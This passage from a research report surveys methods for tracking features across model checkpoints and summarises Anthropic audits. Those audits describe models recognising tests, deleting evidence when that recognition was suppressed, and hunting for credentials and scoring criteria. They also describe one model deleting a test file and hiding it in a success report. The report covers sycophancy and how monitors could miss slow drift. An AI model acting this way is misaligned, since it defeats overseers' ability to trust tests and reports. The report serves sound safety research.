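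Once formed, most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later.

These curves are informative only if decoder norms track how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature. To test this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a single checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms, so the classifiers were usually more accurate where a feature's norm was higher.

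They also used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to simple language tasks, then checked the estimates by removing features. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. Three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen features disrupted each task, and for most tasks those features alone were enough to restore performance. Because a task can depend on different features at different times, tracking only one of them would give a misleading picture of the overall ability.

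The method takes a lot of compute because every checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder weights. For Pythia-160M, the largest crosscoder had about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself.

### Measuring when a feature affects the answer

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints and focused on what features do. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. For each model, they chose four checkpoints where accuracy or activations shifted, then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of those checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

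Their causal measure starts from a choice between a correct and an incorrect next word, such as "has" or "have". A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much the model's preference for the correct word falls when the feature is set to zero. They estimated this with gradients and then compared checkpoints:

RelIE = |IE at checkpoint 2| / (|IE at checkpoint 1| + |IE at checkpoint 2|)

A value near 1 means the feature affects the task mainly at the later checkpoint. With three checkpoints, each has its own share of the feature's effect. A Pythia feature for the word ending "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it faded. One for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82.

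To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and recorded the effect at both checkpoints. RelIE's rank correlation with the results was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for relative decoder norm. The test favours RelIE, which itself estimates the effect of removing a feature, but it still shows that decoder norms are an imperfect guide to when a feature matters. RelIE also ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helped the correct answer early and hurt it equally later would score 0.5 and look unchanged.

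Pythia's accuracy on grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but new features continued to appear and gain influence up to 286 billion tokens. An auditor who looked only at the test scores would have missed almost all of these later changes. In BLOOM, features for individual languages gradually gave way to features shared across languages, especially those with Latin script.

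The latest checkpoint was usually the hardest to reconstruct. In the Pythia triplet, using the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the third. The increase was smaller at earlier checkpoints partly because a barely trained model has little performance to lose. Training the crosscoder took about 6 hours on one A100 for a pair of checkpoints and 12 for a triplet.

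Both studies track grammar and other general language features through pretraining. Neither tracks a disposition or covers post-training, when developers shape most of a chat model's conduct. The studies show that a crosscoder can produce sensible curves for language features across a series of checkpoints, but they don't show that it can do the same for dispositions such as flattery or influence-seeking.

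### Reinforcement learning and other later stages

Work from 2026 applies the idea to post-training, mostly with simpler dictionaries. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They pooled the activations of the original model and all the checkpoints, trained a single SAE on the pool, and measured each feature's drift from the original:

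drift of feature i = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the start

Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. When Du and colleagues added these features' directions to the original model, its score under a grader that required the right format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored.

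They describe the drift as gradual, but about 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Reasoning gains came later and more slowly. An auditor who looked only at the largest changes would have found the quick change in formatting and could easily have missed the slower change in reasoning.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, by contrast, reports that features from supervised fine-tuning settled early, while changes from reinforcement learning continued throughout training. The two studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear how far they disagree.

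Two other studies are closer to tracking model versions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) follows a model as it learns a sequence of tasks, using a crosscoder with one decoder per task. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does look at dispositions. It records activations on 115 neutral prompts at every fine-tuning checkpoint and measures how far they have moved from step 0 along seven trait directions. As a baseline, it also tries a small SAE trained only on the original model. According to Kaplan, the trait directions separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, but they gave little advance warning because they showed significant drift only at about the time the answers became measurably misaligned.

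Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder that spans several successive releases of a deployed model, although developers have compared checkpoints within their own training runs.

### Choosing a dictionary for a series

An auditor tracking features has to decide which versions to train the dictionary on. A dictionary trained on the first version and then frozen keeps the same numbering, so feature 5,000 always refers to the same direction. But it has no dedicated feature for a concept that appears later, so that concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over old features.

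Training the dictionary on the last version reverses the problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a dictionary on the final checkpoint of one reinforcement learning run and applied it to three other runs, on easy, medium and hard problems. It counted 5 features that gained importance for reasoning only in the easy run, 4 only in the medium run and 35 only in the hard run, and describes those from the hard run as qualitatively new. However, every feature in the dictionary came from a different model, trained on all the problems, so the method can show that hard problems strengthen certain features but can't find a feature that exists only in the model trained on hard problems.

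Retraining the dictionary for every version solves this, but feature numbers then no longer correspond across versions. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven Pythia checkpoints and matched features by when they were active. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they correlated the activity of every old feature with that of every new one over 20,000 tokens. They then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and kept matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

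A chain of such matches can end at a feature unrelated to the first. If feature A correlates at 0.5 with B, and B at 0.5 with C, then A and C may be uncorrelated. The study also excluded features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, so it could have missed a feature for a rare kind of misconduct.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares ways to follow features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, though it analyses the matrix that turns activations into token scores rather than the activations themselves. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs worked at each checkpoint, but they needed far more active features, and their feature numbers did not match across checkpoints. A single dictionary spanning all the checkpoints avoided these problems but required many more weights.

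| Dictionary | Can it name later features? | How features match over time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first version | No | Same number | Misses new concepts |
| Frozen after the last version | Yes, if they survive to the end | Same number | Misses concepts that vanished; may fit early versions badly |
| Retrained for each version | Yes | Matching by activity or direction | Wrong or missing matches |
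| One SAE on pooled activations | Yes, for versions in the pool | Same number | A rotated concept can look like a fading one |
| Crosscoder with one decoder per version | Yes, for versions in the series | Same number | Shares one set of feature strengths across versions |

Pooled SAEs and crosscoders work best on a finished series of checkpoints. When another checkpoint is released, the auditor can freeze the dictionary and fit only a new decoder, but then new concepts have no feature. Retraining everything would include those concepts, but the auditor would have to match the new features to the old ones. A sensible compromise is to keep the old dictionary for continuity and train a second one to look for new concepts.

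### Strength, direction and the situations where a feature fires

A concept can change across a series of checkpoints in three ways. If the model represents it more strongly, its feature's decoder norm rises. If the model represents it in a different direction, the cosine similarity between the feature's decoder vectors at different checkpoints falls. If the model starts using it in new situations, the crosscoder can't show this cleanly, which is also true when comparing only two models.

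Feature directions changed a great deal in early pretraining. Ge and colleagues found that most features had nearly unrelated directions before and after step 1,000, and then rotated more slowly. Stecher and colleagues studied about 50 long-lasting features in each of two Pythia models. At step 1,000, these features already fired in much the same places as at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. Replacing the final directions with those from step 1,000 did about as much damage as removing the features.

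A direction taken from a very early checkpoint can fail to detect a concept that later checkpoints still represent. This is probably less of a risk after pretraining, since SAEs trained on base models largely still work on fine-tuned ones. An auditor should still check how well the old dictionary reconstructs each new version's activations.

When a model starts using a concept in different situations, the change can look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. Ge and colleagues found three features for long passages with repeated text, each present during a separate period of training. Their directions were similar, but they fired in slightly different places. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more such features, though almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one at a time. If a flattery feature vanished at release six and a similar one appeared, an auditor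 who read the curves separately might report that the model had lost one tendency and gained another. Searching for features with similar directions and joining their curves would avoid this mistake.

### Comparing with the previous version or with a fixed one

Developers usually compare each new version with the one before it, which *Beyond the Mean* (2026) calls the most routine evaluation in language model development. These comparisons are good at catching sudden changes but can miss slow ones.

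In a hypothetical example, a model gives in to mistaken users in 20% of test conversations, and each release raises the rate by 3% of its current value. The developer investigates any rise of 10% or more.

| Release | Rate | Rise since previous release | Rise since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 20.6% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 3% | 13% |
| 7 | 24.6% | 3% | 23% |
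| 10 | 26.9% | 3% | 34% |

A tendency that grows by 3% with each release is 34% higher after ten releases (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Comparing each release only with the previous one never triggers an investigation, while comparing each with the original triggers one at the fourth release.

Lowering the threshold to 3% would require far more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20.0% to 20.6% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 70,000 independent answers from each version, compared with about 600 for the rise from 20.0% to 26.9%.

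Kaplan proposes two safeguards that would help with any series of checkpoints. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to show how much they differ by chance. The other is to report, whenever a test finds no change, how large a change it could have missed. These limits add up, so ten comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints that could each have missed a two-point rise could together have missed a 20-point rise. Kaplan also found that drift was concentrated in particular dispositions while an overall score across seven dispositions did not move, so each disposition needs its own curve.

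#### What a fixed reference costs

Comparing each release with a fixed early version makes the measured drift larger, but other changes also accumulate. Suppose each release noticeably alters 500 features, a different 500 each time and mostly for harmless reasons. After ten releases, the feature of interest would be one of 5,000 that differ from the original, compared with one of 500 in a diff between consecutive releases.

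Ranking the features by size of change helps separate steady drift from random fluctuations, but not from intended changes. Random fluctuations tend to cancel, so after ten releases they typically add up to about three times a single step (√10 ≈ 3.2), whereas steady drift adds up to ten times or more. Developers also push many properties, such as programming skill, in the same direction at every release. Those intended changes accumulate just as fast as the drift and may be much larger.

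With a curve for every feature, an auditor can look for steady increases as well as large total changes. But some features will rise steadily by chance. If each feature were equally likely to rise or fall at every release, one in 1,024 would rise ten times in a row, or 96 in a dictionary of 98,304 features.

Real releases don't always drift smoothly. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models review the same scientific papers with the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of them as acceptable, Opus 4.7 46%, Opus 4.8 54%, Opus 5 17% and Opus 5.5 12%. Rerunning the first and last models moved only one paper each across the threshold. An alarm set at ten percentage points would have caught two of the four steps between neighbours, and missed a rise of 8 points and a fall of 5. Severity in reviewing is a fairly narrow behaviour, but the example suggests that a series can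 contain both jumps and small steps. It therefore makes sense to compare each checkpoint with the previous one, to see when a change happened, and with a fixed one, to see how much change has built up.

The fixed version also has to remain available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested four commercial models, three of which could later no longer be re-audited under the same name or through the same access route. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old weights and the software to run them, but outsiders depend on the provider. Fixed test texts can also end up in the training data of later models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends adding fresh test scenes alongside the frozen ones. If the two sets begin to give different results, the model may have learned the test while its disposition stayed the same.

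## What developers have found by diffing frontier models

Anthropic has used SAEs, not crosscoders, to compare checkpoints of several Claude models. It published the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its major releases.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes using an SAE to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint. It reconstructed the activations of other checkpoints about equally well and with similar sparsity, so one dictionary could serve for both sides of the comparison. The dictionary is large, with feature numbers above one million. Like any frozen dictionary, it may still lack features for concepts learned later, and the total reconstruction error would hardly reveal a missing feature if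 the concept is weakly represented.

Anthropic ran eight sets of text through the two checkpoints. Four test for misconduct: one each for blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes, and one made up of "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong while it works on a task. The other four test for sycophancy, ask for the model's opinions, or serve as controls (pretraining documents and generic chat questions). For each set, Anthropic averaged every feature's activation over the tokens and looked for the features whose averages had changed most between checkpoints.

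On the misconduct tests, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for any rank below tenth.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
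| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

None of these labels refers to a test. Anthropic interpreted the features together as a sign of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises a situation as a test. It had good reason to, because the model had also begun to say more often in its answers that it was being tested. But this means the diff was not a blind discovery. An auditor with only the ranked lists would have had to pick these features out from others for word fragments, document formatting and colons in data files, which fill much of the same top tens. Anthropic's staff had also labelled all four features by hand.

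The features might have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Anthropic could rule this out for the honeypots, where it measured activations on the prompts alone, but not for the other three tests, where it included the model's answers. But the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so some of the increase there may reflect familiarity with that style. The controls are reassuring, since activations on pretraining documents barely changed, and the large changes on generic chat questions mostly concerned the format of the conversation.

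Some of the other changes looked like improvements. On the sycophancy test, features for factual explanation grew stronger, which fits with other tests in which the model was less sycophantic than before. On the honeypots, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas weakened. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among the changes, though it calls these experiments "far from airtight".

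Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. The UK AI Security Institute had found that the model was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. If Anthropic is right, a diff limited to features found in only one of the compared versions would probably have missed the change.

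### Suppressing the awareness

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. To see how much this mattered, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the features in the table, six were related features found in other ways, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario.

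| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering | Misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one honeypot, the model learns that it has been leaking a company's techniques to students and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses. When Anthropic suppressed one of the directions that represent being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength produced no misconduct on the honeypots, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

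Anthropic found a similar pattern in longer simulated tasks run by an AI auditor. When Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on private user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In most of the extra misconduct, the model went along with harmful instructions or with the direction a scenario suggested, and it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

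The final Sonnet 4.5 did not behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 in any of these experiments. On the honeypots, its worst failure rate was about 9%, against 11% for Sonnet 4, which is too close to show a real difference. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic did not steer Sonnet 4, which may also behave better when it recognises a test. The earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and it failed the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 when Anthropic suppressed some directions. Since the final model did not, Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

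Steering is imprecise, however. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error, and the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. The directions may also partly represent ethics as well as evaluation awareness. Anthropic therefore checked whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering. It collected ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from the earlier checkpoint, because the final model gave too few answers that did not mention the test. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. The predictions were even weaker when Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone.

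Given this weak result, the features can explain only a limited part of how the model's behaviour varies from one answer to the next. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of the features' overall growth, because a feature that is strongly active on almost every honeypot can't do much to distinguish the good answers from the bad ones, even if it makes all of them better.

The diff therefore found a real change, but it mainly affects how to interpret the tests. Zero failures on 100 honeypots is weaker evidence of good conduct if the model regards honeypots as fake. The diff did not uncover a hidden bad goal. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might merely remind the model of its ethical principles. That explanation would be innocent, but the scores would still overstate how well the model behaves in situations that don't look like tests.

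### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic also diffed its next models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on "unsupervised model diffing", which doesn't start from a list of concepts. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ranked SAE features by how much they changed between several post-training checkpoints and inspected the top ones by hand.

Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning in Opus 4.6, and many of the changes matched what the training was meant to achieve. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became stronger on tests of honesty, as did features for doubting supernatural claims on tests of sycophancy. On the blackmail test and similar scenarios, features for AI in science fiction became weaker, so the model may now associate such scenarios less with fiction. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became stronger across a wide range of tests,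 and Anthropic does not explain why.

This result is compatible with Opus 4.6 being aware that it was being tested, because a diff measures change. If a model already recognises tests at the first checkpoint and continues to do so, the diff won't show it. On the blackmail test, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions, and found very high rates of test awareness that the model did not mention in its answers. A diff also can't show how strong a worrying trait was in the starting checkpoint, which an auditor needs to know.

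### Watching features during reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, describes a different use of an SAE. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because of its hacking ability. During its training, Anthropic monitored chosen features instead of comparing whole dictionaries. The procedure had five steps:

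1. List concepts to watch for, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress.
2. Find SAE features for each concept by comparing texts that contain it with similar texts that don't.
3. Sample transcripts from post-training at intervals and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
4. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1% relative to a reference set of transcripts.
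5. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model is only reading about deception, then review the most worrying groups by hand.

Monitoring uses each feature's highest activation, which makes it much more sensitive to brief events than the averages in the Sonnet 4.5 diff. If a feature reaches a strength of 20 on five tokens out of 10,000 and is zero on the rest, its average is only 0.01. Monitoring is also easier to interpret, because somebody has already decided what each feature means. However, it only covers features on a chosen list. Anthropic added features it came across while reading transcripts, but monitoring could still miss a disposition that nobody has thought of.

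The monitoring caught behaviour close to proxy-seeking. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while Mythos Preview searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security activated as the model worked around the tools it had been given and ran commands directly.

In a third case, Anthropic had asked the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it planned this. The solution was valid and may have been harmless in itself, but rewarding it could teach later versions to ignore restrictions they represent as moral.

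Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found through this monitoring, but it never used the feature activations as a training signal. This is a sensible precaution, because training a model to suppress a "deception" feature might teach it to deceive in ways that don't activate the feature, which would make the monitor useless.

### What post-training did to rule-breaking

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task, such as deleting files without permission or searching for login credentials they had not been given. To find out whether post-training had caused this, Anthropic took transcripts in which a post-trained model misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the final model continue from there.

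Cheating on tasks and overeagerness (doing more than the user had authorised) were clearly more common in the post-trained model than in the base model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. Many of the behaviours were already present in the base model. The comparison has two weaknesses. The text before the cut may contain hints of misconduct that a base model would naturally continue. All the transcripts also came from post-trained models that had gone on to misbehave, so the sample leans towards situations that bring out those models' particular faults.

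Anthropic then tried to explain the changes using the model's internals and largely failed. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, and how much a feature affected behaviour had no clear relationship to how much its activation had shifted. This is a serious problem for diffs that rank features by change in activation, because the ranking is most useful if a feature does roughly the same thing in both versions and the large changes are the ones that matter. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature met both conditions quite well, but only in models that OpenAI had deliberately made misbehave.

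Searching the training data sometimes worked better than diffing. Anthropic looked for characteristic phrases and commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced it. Some of the changes may therefore have no general internal cause for a diff to find, because the model may just have learned specific habits from such examples.

#### A feature for danger can also make a model careful

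Even a clear increase in a worrying feature can be hard to interpret. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it began searching a running program's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Turning this feature up made the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse, rather than act more recklessly. Turning it down also reduced the searching, because the model then didn't consider searching memory and continued the task by ordinary means.

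In other settings, a moderate increase in such features made the bad action more likely, and a larger increase made it less likely. Anthropic thinks the features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is forbidden. If a diff shows that such a feature has grown, the new version could be more inclined to break rules or more alert to the danger of breaking them. The auditor has to steer at several strengths on realistic tasks to find out which.

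Anthropic had more success with a small set of directions chosen in advance. Directions for traits such as caution and perfectionism were more active in the post-trained model than in the base model on the same text. Steering towards these traits made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. These results fit with the modest fall in destructive actions after post-training, but this approach only tests an explanation the researchers had already thought of.

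### Turning activations into text

The tool that described Opus 4.6's activations was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and Anthropic used NLAs again in its audits of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they work. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, called the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the error small:

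error = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so they first train both models on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. They also penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

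An SAE can only describe an activation with the features in its dictionary, whereas an NLA can produce any text. This difference mattered in the Mythos Preview audit. In one training episode, the model had to fix failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. SAE features for rule-breaking were active, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this", although the model never mentioned grading in its text. Anthropic suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. A diff made with that SAE could not have shown this awareness growing, though an auditor looking for proxy-seeking would want to see it.

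Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thoughts about grading influenced what Mythos Preview did in that case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test like this on Opus 4.6 in a toy setting. They asked the model for an odd number while the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that affected its choice.

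Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain false details about the text, such as the name of a king who is not in it, although the general theme is usually right. They recommend trusting themes over details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens. This advice is based on claims about the text, which are much easier to verify than claims about what a model is thinking.

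An NLA reads one model at a time, so it does not replace a diff. An auditor can run two versions on the same text and compare the descriptions, but each version may need its own NLA, and the two NLAs may tend to mention or invent different things. In tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, NLAs scored below the Activation Difference Lens. NLAs seem better suited to explaining a suspicious transcript than to finding a small change between two versions.

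### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Feature monitoring has become routine at Anthropic, which used it again for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, from May, the analysis of the model's internals consists of feature monitoring, tests of evaluation awareness and a search for hidden thoughts about grading. It does not include a ranking of features that changed between checkpoints.

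For that search, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes and ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned one. In about 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates. The rates are also averages over all of training, so they can't show whether the model thought about graders more often by the end.

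Anthropic also had Claude use interpretability tools to investigate suspicious transcripts, looking for places where the model's activations didn't match its stated reasoning. In some cases of sycophancy, Opus 4.8 gave up a correct claim after a user objected, and a "not legitimate" feature became active as it did so. This is some sign that the model registered its new answer as wrong, which a test of its answers alone could not show.

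Anthropic has continued to suppress evaluation awareness in new models to see how they behave without it. The results have changed over time:

| Model | Behaviour that increased most | Behaviour that stayed rare |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Complying with harmful instructions | Pursuing harmful goals unprompted |
| Opus 4.6 | Cooperating with misuse and harmful system prompts | Blackmail and research sabotage |
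| Mythos Preview | Cooperating with misuse | Serious deception |
| Opus 4.8 | Cooperating with misuse, deceiving users, leaving out important facts | Self-preservation and power-seeking |

Opus 4.7 seems to belong in the same group as Opus 4.8. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary by an outside reader, Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the Opus 4.7 alignment assessment. The review noted that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception in that model more than in other recent models.

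The measurements are too inconsistent to establish a drift from compliance towards dishonesty, although the table appears to show one. Anthropic did not suppress the same directions or use the same test scenarios for all four models, and it set the steering strength for Sonnet 4.5 differently from the other three. In Opus 4.8, the steering also reduced output quality, and unrelated control directions had similar but smaller effects. To test whether the trend is real, Anthropic would have to run the same procedure on all four models.

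Outsiders have to judge these analyses from what Anthropic publishes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's evaluation awareness. It also points out that most of the evaluators are Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the analyses of the model's internals, where Claude writes many of the feature labels, filters the flagged transcripts and judges the NLA's descriptions. Claude might not flag a tendency that the whole model family shares.

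## Whether slow drift towards proxies or influence would show

Anthropic compared checkpoints of one model at a time, and the main change it found in Sonnet 4.5 was already partly visible in the model's answers. Drift over many releases is harder to catch. A diff will reveal it only if the disposition has a recognisable trace inside the model, the texts activate that trace, the change is large enough for the crosscoder to learn a feature for it, someone interprets the feature correctly, and the reference version doesn't already have the same problem. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

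Nobody knows the real probabilities, but they are probably lower for influence-seeking than for proxy-seeking.

### A trace that somebody could recognise

Proxy-seeking seems likely to leave traces in a model's activations. In Mythos Preview, for example, an NLA detected unspoken thoughts about a grader. But a diff can show only the traces that its dictionary captures, and Anthropic found no SAE feature for those thoughts.

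Broad traits may not have a single feature of their own either. In the crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained, the closest feature to Llama's sycophancy direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it, and the closest matches for "evil" and hallucination were 0.35 and 0.26. Squaring a cosine similarity gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so the closest feature covers about 14% of the sycophancy direction, 12% of the "evil" direction and 7% of the hallucination direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted low values because they meant to test the crosscoder on directions it had not already learned, but such values are a problem for an auditor who reads features one at a time.

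Sycophancy is at least related to proxy-seeking, but "evil" is a poor substitute for influence-seeking, because the influence-seeking system in Christiano's post looks helpful as long as looking helpful serves it.

### Texts that bring the disposition out

A standard diff runs both versions over the same text. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a formula that makes clear what this leaves out. They study how reinforcement learning can raise a trait that the reward never mentions, because the trait tends to occur in answers that score well. Give each answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. Then, averaging over the old version's answers:

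change in average trait score = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is the part of the change that comes from the model giving different answers. Δs is the change in the score of a fixed answer. It is zero if the score depends only on the text, but can be nonzero if the score is a feature's activation.

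Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of those answers 1.03 times as likely. The other answers must then become 0.9925 times as likely on average, and the rate of flattery rises to 20.6%. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.03 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, which is the full rise.

A diff on fixed text can detect only changes of the Δs kind, because it holds the answers constant. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, for 20 updates on arithmetic word problems, and tracked 15 SAE features at layer 12. The activations at that layer on any given text could not change, so a diff there on fixed text would have found nothing. Yet on the model's own answers, the features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and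 those that correlated negatively generally became less active.

The frozen layers make this an extreme case. In ordinary training the middle layers change too, and even here a diff at a later layer might have found a difference. An auditor who can run both versions can estimate the missing part by scoring the old version's answers and computing how likely each version is to give them. In the experiment, these estimates correlated at 0.98 with the changes Soubki and colleagues measured from one update to the next. They would probably be less reliable for releases far apart, because a long answer can be thousands of times more likely under one release than the other, and a few such answers would dominate the average.

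Whether drift would show also depends on the prompts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test of two Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Fall between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
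| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

One sentence in the prompt doubles the apparent fall in cheating. This result is tentative and comes from one environment, but a badly chosen prompt could just as easily hide a rise.

Text that can elicit proxy-seeking is easy to find, since any coding task with a flawed grader will do. To elicit influence-seeking, the text must give the model an opportunity to gain access or avoid being replaced. Few web pages or chat transcripts do this, and current models often recognise staged opportunities as fake.

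### A change large enough to earn a feature

Splitting a change into small steps makes it disproportionately harder to detect, because a crosscoder is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose each of ten releases lengthens one component of the activations by 0.01. The original and the tenth release then differ by 0.1, so a feature for that difference lowers the squared error by 0.1² = 0.01. Although the difference between neighbouring releases is a tenth as large, a feature for it lowers the squared error by only 0.01² = 0.0001, which is a hundredth as much.

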